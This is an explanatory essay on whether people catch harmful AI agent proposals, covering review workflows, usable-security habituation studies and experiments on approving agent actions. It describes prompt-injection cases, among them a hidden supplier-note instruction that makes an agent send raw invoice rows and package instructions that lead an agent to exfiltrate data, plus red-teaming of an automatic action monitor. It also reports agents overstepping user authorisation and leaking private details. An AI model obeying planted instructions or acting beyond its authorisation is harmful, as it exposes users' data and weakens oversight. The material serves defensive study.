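NVIDIA's *Agent Blueprint Patterns* puts review before the change because reading can be repeated but approved writes, such as merging a commit, are often hard to reverse. Agents write only to their own branch, repository or scratch space, and propose changes to shared work through a merge request (also called a pull request) instead of pushing directly. When an assistant handles mail and chat, a person reviews each message before the assistant sends, forwards or deletes it.

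NVIDIA calls merge request review "the last line of defense", after a sandbox, a list of permitted network addresses and a system that keeps passwords away from the agent. The reviewer also becomes accountable for the change. That gives them a reason to read carefully, but it may be unfair if the merge request does not show the source of the danger.

### A small model

A simple formula shows how these conditions combine. Suppose an agent makes N proposals, and a share b of them is harmful. Of the harmful ones, a share e takes effect before or outside review. The reviewer catches a share d of the rest, so the unsafe approval rate is 1 − d. The expected number of harms is:

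N · b · [e + (1 − e)(1 − d)]

If 1% of 1,000 proposals are harmful, with e = 0.2 and d = 0.5, two of the ten harmful proposals do their damage before or outside review. The reviewer catches four of the other eight, which leaves six harms. Even a perfect reviewer would not prevent the first two. These figures and the others in the table are illustrative, and all assume the same ten harmful proposals.

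| Case | e | d | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Perfect reviewer | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing escapes review | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Better reviewer, leakier checkpoint | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Attacker hides every harm | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.2 |

The argument from familiarity is about d. Early effects, self-approval and changes after approval all raise e, whether or not people know the workflow. So a familiar checkpoint can do worse than an unfamiliar one even if people review much better at it. In the table, six harms get through when a reviewer catches 80% of what reaches them but half the harms bypass the checkpoint. Only five get through when a reviewer catches 50% at a permission prompt that nothing bypasses. An invitation that notifies guests at once could easily be a checkpoint that many harms bypass.

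The formula also shows where to spend effort. The bracket multiplies out to 1 − d(1 − e), so sealing the checkpoint against early effects helps in proportion to how much the reviewer catches. It prevents one harm in ten if the reviewer catches half of what they see, two in ten if they catch everything, and none if they catch nothing, because they will then approve the same harms a little later.

The last row matters most for attacks. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harms that are visible in the proposal and 10% of those that are not. With equal numbers of each, d is 0.5. An attacker who knows this will use only the hidden kind, which lowers d to 0.1. Detection rates from experiments with honest mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to detection rates for prompt injection.

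The model counts a leaked customer list and a misspelled name as one harm each, regardless of whether anyone can undo them. It also omits good proposals that a suspicious reviewer rejects, so a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect. And it treats d as fixed, though people probably review less well when they have more to review. If the agent made 2,000 proposals instead of 1,000 and d fell from 0.5 to 0.25 as a result, the expected harms would rise from 6 to 16.

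### What the two surveys found

Wang and colleagues counted the controls available in the 21 production systems in their study as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set the scope of the agent's access, fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, and fourteen let someone write policies. None let users label data as trusted or untrusted, and none used "intent anchoring", in which software checks each action against the user's original request. The lack of trust labels matters for drafts because a label could warn a reviewer that a stranger's text had influenced the message.

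The researchers call this agreement among companies a natural experiment that supports keeping people involved, which seems too strong. Companies may copy one another, or add prompts because they are easy to build and shift responsibility to the user, and counting features does not show that the features prevent harm. Wang and colleagues themselves describe current forms of human involvement as "broken". They point out that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's access, while only two of the systems supported narrowing it.

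Michael and Roesner looked for three aims in their 21 proposed permission systems: little work for the user (12 proposals), rules with a formal basis (11), and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgment (12). None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

The five commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions, with exceptions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a reopened old session kept its permission to read or delete files in a folder. As far as the researchers could tell, users could remove that permission for good only through the operating system's controls or by uninstalling the app. This falls well short of the coworker strategy, which is supposed to let an operator withdraw all access within minutes.

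The two surveys conflict on one point. Wang and colleagues found no product that checks actions against the user's request, yet Claude told Michael and Roesner that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. But Wang and colleagues relied on public documents and acknowledge that products may contain undisclosed mechanisms, so they may have found no such check only because no company had described one.

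Neither survey treats familiar workflows as a category, so neither can show how common the coworker strategy is or whether products that use it do better. Wang and colleagues classify the pull request as a form of approval. Their clearest case is Devin, a coding agent whose user approves a plan first and a pull request at the end.

GitHub's products suggest that a familiar checkpoint needs a place to hold work until a person reviews it. GitHub's cloud agent works in a temporary remote environment and submits a pull request. Its command-line agent works on the user's computer, where deleting a file takes effect at once, and it asks permission before changing files or running potentially dangerous commands. Many things that agents do, such as deleting an email or logging in to a website, have no customary draft form, so a designer who wants a person to decide on them has to build one or use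 a permission prompt.

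## Experiments from usable security before AI agents

Learning whether users read a draft before approving it requires studying people, because product documentation can show only that the draft waits for approval. Researchers in usable security, the field that studies how people deal with warnings, permissions and encryption, ran such studies for decades before anyone had to approve an AI agent's work. None of the studies in this section tested an AI agent, but they matter to the coworker strategy because they show what people do when a security decision resembles something they already know.

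### Known tasks and known screens

Familiarity can make people better or worse at noticing problems. A programmer who has reviewed code for ten years knows the task well enough to recognize what a careless change tends to look like. But people also stop reading a screen when they have seen it, or something like it, too often. Most people can dismiss a cookie notice in under a second, though few could explain what they agreed to.

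OpenClaw Secure Implementation's argument that competence transfers applies to familiar tasks, while habituation is mainly a problem with familiar screens. For an experienced programmer, a pull request page involves both a familiar task and a familiar screen, so its familiarity could improve reviews in some ways and worsen them in others. The same programmer reading a diff in an unfamiliar tool would be doing a familiar task on a new screen. The cookie notice is a familiar screen that involves no familiar task.

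### Dialogs that look like other dialogs

The largest experiment on familiar-looking screens is Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010). They showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in twelve versions that differed partly in how politely they asked and whether the buttons presented agreement as a choice. Polite requests and buttons that presented a choice made users less likely to agree, although social psychologists had found that politeness has the opposite effect.

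Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to software licence agreements, which they say have trained people to accept any dialog that interrupts them. The more a dialog looks like a licence agreement, the more blindly people accept it, and a polite request doesn't look much like one. This happened even among users of a privacy tool, who presumably care more than most people about what they agree to.

The sample is huge and the users were going about their ordinary business, which is rare in this field. But the data don't fully support the explanation. The researchers did not know how many licence agreements each person had clicked through, and they call the link to licences a presumption. People who see a button that presents agreement as a choice also learn that they can refuse, so some of the drop in consent may come from better information. Consenting was also not clearly a mistake, so the experiment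 doesn't give even an approximate rate of unsafe approvals.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested the spread of habituation directly. They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants saw a small notification reporting how well they were doing and had to click "continue". At some point a security message appeared instead of the notification, and the task ended.

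The researchers randomly varied when participants saw the security message and which of several forms it took. Half saw it after their first picture, before any notification, and half saw it after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed fourteen notifications. The form most like the notification was a browser's request for the user's location, and the next most similar was a request to install a browser extension. Two others, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that contained macros, looked quite different.

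People who had dismissed the notifications paid less attention to the security message, judging by their mouse movements, and were less likely to choose the safer option. The size of the effect depended on how closely the message resembled the notification. To check whether participants were just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. They concluded that fatigue did not explain the result.

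This is good evidence that people can become habituated to a warning they have never seen, after only fourteen notifications and about five minutes. Participants also believed the danger was real, because the researchers had told them the pictures came from outside websites that might be unsafe. One participant, a software engineer with a background in cybersecurity, admitted to being fooled.

The experiment's result probably applies better to a "send" button than to the text of a draft. The notifications contained almost nothing participants needed to know. Participants also had a reason to hurry, because they had ten seconds for each picture and saw their bonus shrink on the screen after every mistake, although the researchers eventually paid everyone in full.

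A journal article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two in the field and one using brain scans. According to the article, designers can reduce the carry-over by making warnings look different or by requiring a different response to them.

Lack of attention is not always the main problem. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed the permissions an app wanted just before the user installed it, so regular users had seen the list many times. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

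Habituation may explain the 17%, but it can't easily explain the 3%, because the survey asked people directly about the permissions and they still didn't know what the words meant. Android's list was a familiar screen, but most people had never learned the task it required, so a more eye-catching design would only have led them to read something they could not judge. The study did not compare the list with any alternative, so it cannot show how much habituation and poor comprehension each contributed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, argue that approval prompts for agents have the same two problems.

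### Changing how a warning looks

If people stop noticing a warning because it always looks the same, a designer can make it look different each time. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) tested these "polymorphic" warnings with brain scans and, in a separate experiment, mouse tracking. With ordinary warnings, activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw one and kept falling after that. It fell much less with polymorphic warnings.

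A smaller response in the visual areas does not necessarily mean a worse decision. People recognise a stop sign with less effort than an unknown sign, and they still stop. The brain scans therefore need support from studies of behaviour over a longer period.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, followed people through a five-day working week and found the same pattern, with the changing warnings keeping their advantage throughout. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings. By the end, people heeded the standard warnings much less. Adherence to the changing warnings declined much more slowly and remained high. A summary from BYU Marriott School of Business, *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), reports 20 percent more adherence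 when the appearance of warnings changed slightly.

Although three weeks is long for an experiment, people would use an assistant for much longer, and they might eventually get used to the variety as well. The warnings also only had to make people stop and choose the safe option, whereas someone reviewing a draft has to work out whether anything is wrong with it. A coloured border that changes every day might get the developer to look at the attachment, but it would not show them which database table the attachment came from.

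Even so, these experiments suggest a way to keep the useful kind of familiarity without the harmful kind. An assistant could present its work as an email, which the user knows how to judge, but in a window that looks different from the one where the user approves their own emails. It could also ask for a different response, such as typing the recipient's name instead of pressing "send". This is compatible with the argument that competence transfers, since the competence lies in judging the email.

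### Keys, locks and quill pens

Designers often try to make unfamiliar security tasks easier by using pictures of familiar things. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) is a well-known test of a program that did this, PGP 5.0, which encrypts email. PGP gives each user a pair of keys. Other people use the public key to encrypt messages to that user, and only the matching private key can decrypt them. The user also signs messages with the private key so that others can check who sent them. PGP's buttons showed a sealed envelope shaped like a padlock, an open envelope with a key in it, and a blue quill pen.

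Before testing the program on anyone, Whitten and Tygar worked through it themselves, looking for places where a beginner would go wrong. They thought the lock and key helped get the basic idea across. But an ordinary lock opens and closes with the same key, so Whitten and Tygar expected users to assume they could decrypt anything they had encrypted. The quill pen showed that the button was for signing, but not that signing used the user's private key.

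They also criticised the window for choosing a message's recipients. It showed people, drawn as little heads, when the user had to choose keys. The heads hid each person's key type, and some types would not work with older versions of the program. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended matching the user's own picture of what they want to protect, and a list of recipients does match it, but here it hid information the user needed.

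Twelve experienced email users then took part in a laboratory test. None could explain the difference between public and private key encryption. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign who had to send five colleagues a secret itinerary in a signed and encrypted email. They had 90 minutes, the manuals, and a short lesson on the email program. A researcher playing the colleagues answered the participants' emails.

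Only a third of the participants managed to sign and encrypt the message correctly. Eleven worked out how to encrypt, but seven of those used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read the message. Another participant made a new pair of keys for each colleague. Three who wanted to publish their public keys worried that they would give away their private keys too, because the program drew each pair as a single icon.

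Someone thinking of their front door would use their own key, which fits the prediction about locks. But the study didn't test a version of PGP without the pictures, so it isn't clear how many mistakes the pictures caused. Public key encryption is hard to grasp however it is described. Twelve people are also too few for precise rates, and Whitten and Tygar say they wanted to find extreme problems, not to compare participants.

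Three of the twelve participants emailed the secret without encrypting it. Two noticed at once, but the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it for him. All three knew how to send an email, which was enough to leak the secret, but this did not make them good at the security task that came with it. Approving a draft can also come with a security task, such as checking where an attachment came from.

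Whitten and Tygar's definition of usable security software first requires that people "are reliably made aware of the security tasks they need to perform". An ordinary email draft meets this requirement poorly, because nothing in it prompts the developer to check whether a stranger's text influenced the assistant that wrote it.

Whitten and Tygar still planned to look for metaphors that matched the security functions more accurately, along with a model of security small enough to explain quickly.

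### Firewalls, where a picture helped

A firewall decides which programs and outside computers may connect. In *Towards improving the usability of personal firewalls*, Raja (2011) reports two attempts to make firewalls easier to understand, only one of which used a metaphor.

The first attempt involved the firewall in Windows Vista, which users often misconfigured because they misunderstood how it worked. Raja and her colleagues redesigned its screens to show more accurately what the firewall was doing. In a laboratory study, people who used the new version understood the configuration better and made fewer potentially dangerous errors. The redesign was close to what Halasz and Moran had recommended in 1982, which was to teach people how a system works without comparing it to something else.

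The researchers then found that few people would see those screens. In *It's Too Complicated, So I Turned It Off!* (2010), Raja, Hawkey and colleagues interviewed a varied group of users. Most did not know what a firewall does, and most dealt with theirs only when a warning prompted them to allow or block a connection.

In a second attempt, Raja designed warnings that showed the firewall as a physical barrier, with images such as a brick wall, a locked door and a bandit. In another laboratory study, people understood these warnings better than ones based on a popular firewall's. They also better understood the risk, the purpose of a firewall and what their choice would do, and they were more likely to act safely.

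A wall and a door helped when a lock and a key had not helped enough, probably because the comparison holds at the point where the user has to decide. Allowing a connection is roughly like choosing whether to open the door to someone who wants to come in. PGP's users, by contrast, had to decide which of several keys to use, and nothing they knew about household keys would have given them the right answer.

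The firewall study doesn't establish this, because the new warnings may have explained more than the old ones, and a clear explanation without a bandit might have worked as well. Laboratory participants also see each warning only a few times, so the result is weak evidence of how well the pictures would work after a few months of daily use.

If the result holds up, it helps purpose-built controls more than the coworker strategy. NVIDIA's gateway makes an operator approve each connection to an unlisted site, which is almost the same decision that a firewall warning requires. A well-chosen picture could help operators learn such a control faster, and the guide's case against novel security models depends on that learning taking long enough to be dangerous.

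### Private windows and padlocks

Some familiar words and symbols mislead people because they suggest more protection than the software provides. When the user closes a private browsing window, for example, the browser discards the history and cookies from that session. This hides the session from other people who use the same computer, but hides very little from websites or the internet provider.

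In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) asked 460 people online what private browsing would do in twenty situations. Each participant first read one of thirteen explanations of the mode, twelve of which came from the desktop and mobile versions of popular browsers. The browsers' explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions the researchers tested. Many participants still believed that private browsing would protect them from viruses, or stop websites and network providers from tracking them.

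The study measured beliefs, not behaviour, and it can't show whether another name would have worked better because every participant was asked about a "private" mode. It does show that a few lines of text do little to correct a misleading first impression. This suggests that if agents' drafts look like everyone else's, adding a sentence to explain how they differ probably won't be enough.

*Iconography of Security*, published by 24 ways, notes that designers often use locks, keys and shields as physical analogies for digital protection. The browser padlock meant that the connection to the website was encrypted, so nobody in between could read or alter the data. It never indicated that the website's owner was honest.

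In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking tasks, then removed the signs of an encrypted connection, including the padlock. No participant withheld a password because of this. The researchers also removed a picture that customers were supposed to recognise before logging in, and 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts still entered their passwords. So people did not notice, or did not care, when a familiar sign of safety was missing. Other participants, who were playing a role with made-up accounts, behaved less securely than those with their own money at stake. That is a reason for caution about any experiment in which nothing real can go wrong, including Whitten and Tygar's campaign.

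Google's Chrome team announced in 2023 that it would replace the padlock icon. In its 2021 research, only 11% of participants had correctly understood what the icon meant. The team said this confusion was harmful because nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) also used encryption and so showed the padlock. Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon that suggests settings, and kept its warning for unencrypted sites.

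When few sites used encryption, the padlock helped careful people judge a site, but it stopped helping them tell good sites from bad once almost every site had it, including the fraudulent ones. Official advice can still rely on it in a narrower way. The banner on the US government's page for *The Fog of Warnings* says that a lock means the visitor has safely connected to the .gov website. This advice is sound only because the banner also tells visitors to check for .gov.

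Something similar may be happening to well-written emails. A clear, polite draft used to be modest evidence that its author had taken care over it. Agents write clear, polite drafts even when they have made a mistake, such as attaching the wrong spreadsheet.

### The comparison nobody made

"Familiar" has two meanings, and little of this research concerns the one that the coworker strategy relies on.

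| What people faced | Did they know how to judge it? | Had they seen many like it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent dialog in a privacy tool | Unclear | Yes |
| Security message after notifications | Unclear | Yes, from the notifications |
| Android permission list | Mostly not | Yes |
| PGP | No, though they knew email | No, but the pictures were of familiar things |
| Firewall warning with physical images | Mostly not | No, but the pictures were of familiar things |
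| Private browsing window | Mostly not | Yes |
| Browser padlock | Mostly not | Yes |

No experiment in the table has a clear "yes" in the middle column and also compares a known workflow with a purpose-built control. The experiments give good reason to worry about known screens, but they barely test known tasks. The consent dialog results therefore don't prove that pull requests don't work, because an experienced programmer knows how to review a diff, while the people who accepted those dialogs had no reviewing skill to apply.

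An experiment could separate the effect of reviewing skill from the effect of a familiar page. Experienced reviewers and programmers who had never reviewed code would get the same code changes, some of them harmful. Half of each group would use the standard pull request page, and half would use an unfamiliar layout with exactly the same information. If the experienced reviewers approved fewer harmful changes than the other programmers in both layouts, the difference would come from their skill, and the page could change without much loss. If they did better only on the standard page, that would support the guide's advice to leave the whole workflow as it is. If both groups did better with the unfamiliar layout, the standard page would be part of the reason harmful changes get approved.

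The experiment would also have to run for weeks. Vance and colleagues produced an effect with only fourteen notifications, but their study doesn't show how many good pull requests it would take for a reviewer to stop reading new ones.

Adding an agent would change the test again, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction can word its proposal to suit the person who will approve it. PGP's icons and Android's permission lists stayed the same whatever the user did, so a person who learned to read them correctly would have remained safe.

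## Experiments in which people approve an AI agent's work

A few researchers have tested how well people judge what an AI agent proposes. Two of the experiments used familiar objects (a message draft and a suggested code change). The others used permission prompts, written policies or records of the agent's actions.

### Messages people would not have written themselves

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) describes the experiment closest to reviewing an email draft. Each of the 300 participants, all US adults, imagined one of six situations, such as answering their mother's questions about work or posting about a trip on Facebook. They read invented personal data and wrote a message. Then they saw a message an AI agent had written from the same data, and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both looked good. The researchers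 had not mentioned privacy up to that point.

All the agent's messages revealed sensitive information. The reply to the mother contained confidential information about the user's employer, and a therapist's Facebook post described a patient's recovery. After choosing, participants learned what the agent had disclosed and to whom, and rated how harmful each disclosure was. The researchers counted a disclosure only if the participant rated it at least "somewhat harmful".

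On average, participants' own messages disclosed 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. The messages they chose disclosed 38.4% if the researchers counted people who liked both messages as choosing their own, and 55.0% if they counted them as choosing the agent's. Zhang and colleagues favour the higher figure because the agent's message is the default in real use and these people had no objection to it. The higher figure does seem closer to ordinary use, since someone supervising an assistant usually has no message of their own to fall back on.

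This result is a problem for the claim that competence transfers. Participants mostly knew what to leave out, because they had left it out of their own messages, but many did not apply that knowledge when they read someone else's. Readers can judge a message by whether it sounds right, without deciding whether to include each fact as a writer must. Only 28.3% of participants chose their own message and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others talked about tone, wording or what they thought of AI, and some of them chose the safer message for reasons unrelated to safety.

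The experiment has several limits. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers picked cases in which the agent had leaked every sensitive item, so the results don't show how often agents leak. Participants compared messages but didn't send any. They also couldn't edit the agent's message, as a user would after noticing one bad sentence in a good draft. Because they rated the harm after the researchers had explained it, some may have called a disclosure harmful that would not otherwise have bothered them. However, writing their own message first gave them a reason to think about its contents, and Zhang and colleagues suspect people would do worse without that step.

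No clear replication with current models seems to exist. Other researchers have continued to test agents without human reviewers. *Capable but Careless* (2026), for example, gives an agent some facts that its output must include and others that it must leave out, then checks the message, calendar event or post it produces. It also adjusts for refusals by dividing the leakage rate by the share of tasks the agent attempts. An agent that refuses half its tasks and leaks in 10% of all of them therefore gets a rate of 20%. The test measures how often a bad draft would reach a reviewer, not how often the reviewer would stop it.

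### Code suggestions and the AI label

Programmers reviewing a pull request can propose a small revision that others accept or reject with one click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to judge such a revision. Some participants saw simple code and others complex code. Each revision was labeled as written by either a human or an AI, and some revisions were correct while others were wrong.

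People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistically supported effect of the label and no sign that it changed the effect of complexity, but the experiment could have missed a small effect.

*Plausible Is Not Enough*, by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), reviews other experiments on labeling code as machine-written, with mixed results. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine, though the machine was an older repair tool, not a modern agent. In another, with 28 students, those who knew that a language model had written some code put more effort into certain kinds of checking.

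If reviewers treat AI suggestions as they treat human ones, their old habits carry over, as the coworker strategy assumes. But Singh and colleagues show that those habits fail more often on difficult code, whether it is attributed to a person or an AI. An operator would probably gain more by asking the agent for simple changes than by adding a label. However, the experiment used incorrect revisions, not malicious ones. An attacker who can choose the code could make it complex on purpose.

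### Permission prompts and an automatic check

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automatic check of the agent's actions replaces most of the permission prompts that users used to answer.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without any check. An AI model checks most other actions, such as commands to the computer and web requests. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

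The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that the agent could persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because they could contain planted instructions. This reduces the circularity that Wang and colleagues object to when one language model guards another. Someone reviewing a pull request, by contrast, usually reads the agent's explanation of the change.

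Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this check with human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

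The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are detailed enough to fill in all four combinations:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If testers and the automatic check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than the check did alone. The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, refusing about 5% of those and about 15% of the ones it caught. So people were a poor backup here, although they might pay more attention if they saw only the cases that an automatic check marked as uncertain.

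Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation research predicts this drop, but it may also reflect differences between people. Those who click quickly probably reach 50 prompts sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the dangerous prompt's position. Habituation within the session can't explain why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. They may have stopped reading such prompts long before the study, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened in an environment that wasn't theirs.

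### Why a rejected plan is not a detected danger

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. But when Claude presents a plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic thinks this suggests that users scrutinise plans more than individual commands.

That may well be true, and it fits the argument that people read a draft because they care about what it says. A plan contains decisions that the user has opinions about, and someone who sends it back has presumably read at least some of it. But the figures don't show that people catch more dangers in plans, because a user might reject a safe plan for being too ambitious, solving the wrong problem or using a tool they dislike.

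Suppose that a share b of proposals is harmful, people catch a share d of those, and they reject a share r of the harmless ones. The overall rejection rate is then:

b · d + (1 − b) · r

If 1% of plans are harmful and people reject 39% of all plans, they could be catching every harmful plan and rejecting 38.4% of the harmless ones, or catching no harmful plans and rejecting 39.4% of the harmless ones. The overall rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how well people catch harmful plans.

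The same goes for permission prompts. If 1% of them were harmful, people who refused all of those and 2% of the harmless ones would still approve 97% of prompts. The high approval rate alone is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and the experiment with planted commands is much better evidence. Anthropic hasn't published an equivalent experiment for plans, which would insert a harmful step into one plan and count how many people object to it.

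Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. A control that people switch off protects them less than experiments suggest. This is an argument for familiar workflows such as reviewing email drafts, because few people would want a setting that sends all their drafts unread.

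### A company's test of its own product

Anthropic designed the automatic check, commissioned the experiment and benefits if customers let agents run for longer. It also chose what counted as a "clearly dangerous" command. The check looks for destructive actions, so it should perform best on obviously destructive commands. The sample was large enough that chance could shift the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way. The more serious doubt is whether people would behave the same way on their own projects. The testers were guarding a test environment, and bank customers in an earlier experiment behaved less securely when the accounts were not their own.

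The check looked a little weaker in Anthropic's earlier tests, which included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

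The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found serious harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they can't show how often serious harm occurs in either mode overall.

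Outside firms ran two further tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to find the check's weaknesses, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so that test measures the models' resistance to injection more than it measures the check.

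The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the package's tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. Willison would rather give agents no access to data or tools that they could do harm with if someone misled them. The coworker strategy takes the same approach by giving the assistant its own limited accounts.

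Auto mode replaces permission prompts, but its users still rely on pull requests. Anthropic lets the agent edit project files without a check partly because people can review those edits later through version control, which records every change to the code. Two of the customers it describes, Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, have agents work in auto mode and hand finished pull requests to engineers. Harmful code could still get through if those engineers are as inattentive as the testers were, and Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether this happens.

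In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans. The published comparison covers only Claude Code, so it doesn't show how well the check would work on an email to a customer, where a single sentence may cause the harm.

### Showing reviewers where the data came from

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people approve fewer harmful actions when they can see what led up to them. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine. This is almost the same problem as the developer's spreadsheet of other customers' details.

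In the study, published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens. The plainest gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, a "ledger", had the same facts as the log but connected the relevant events and showed their combined result, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. Each person made twelve decisions (960 in total), half of them about harmful proposals.

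| Screen | Unsafe approvals | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Hossain and colleagues' main comparison is between the log and the ledger, because the two contain identical facts. After adjustment, people approved harmful proposals 7.9 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the result is consistent with no effect. The ledger didn't help with harms that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals on each screen.

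Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the short description. This supports the view that missing information is a large part of the problem, whether or not the checkpoint is familiar. An ordinary email draft is probably most like the second screen, so adding a record of the assistant's sources could reduce unsafe approvals of drafts too.

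However, someone with eighty proposals a day would need about 44 minutes to review them with the ledger, compared with 22 with the plain screen. Half the proposals these volunteers saw were also harmful, which would make anyone suspicious. An operator who sees one harmful proposal a month might soon stop reading the ledger as well.

The software behind the ledger could also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small models and no human reviewers, it cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also stopped a few harmless tasks. As with auto mode, much of the protection came from software, which avoids the problem of reviewer fatigue, but this software needs a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's actions.

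### When explanations make people too confident

More information can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent's work. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used everyday tasks with no attacker.

In the first study, participants could read a step-by-step account of what the agent did. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

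The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the designs, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible.

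For the last study, the researchers built a screen around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the evidence. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73% on the older screen. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they rated their confidence in it at 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 on the older screen. The study had twelve people, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

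As part of the coworker strategy, OpenClaw Secure Implementation has the assistant attach its assumptions to its work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people liked seeing assumptions and sometimes used them to catch mistakes. But a neat list can also reassure a reviewer who should be worried. The list in their study relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly counted a requirement as met, the screen showed a green tick. Hossain and colleagues built their ledger from records that the agent couldn't write, which should avoid this problem.

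### Rules written in advance

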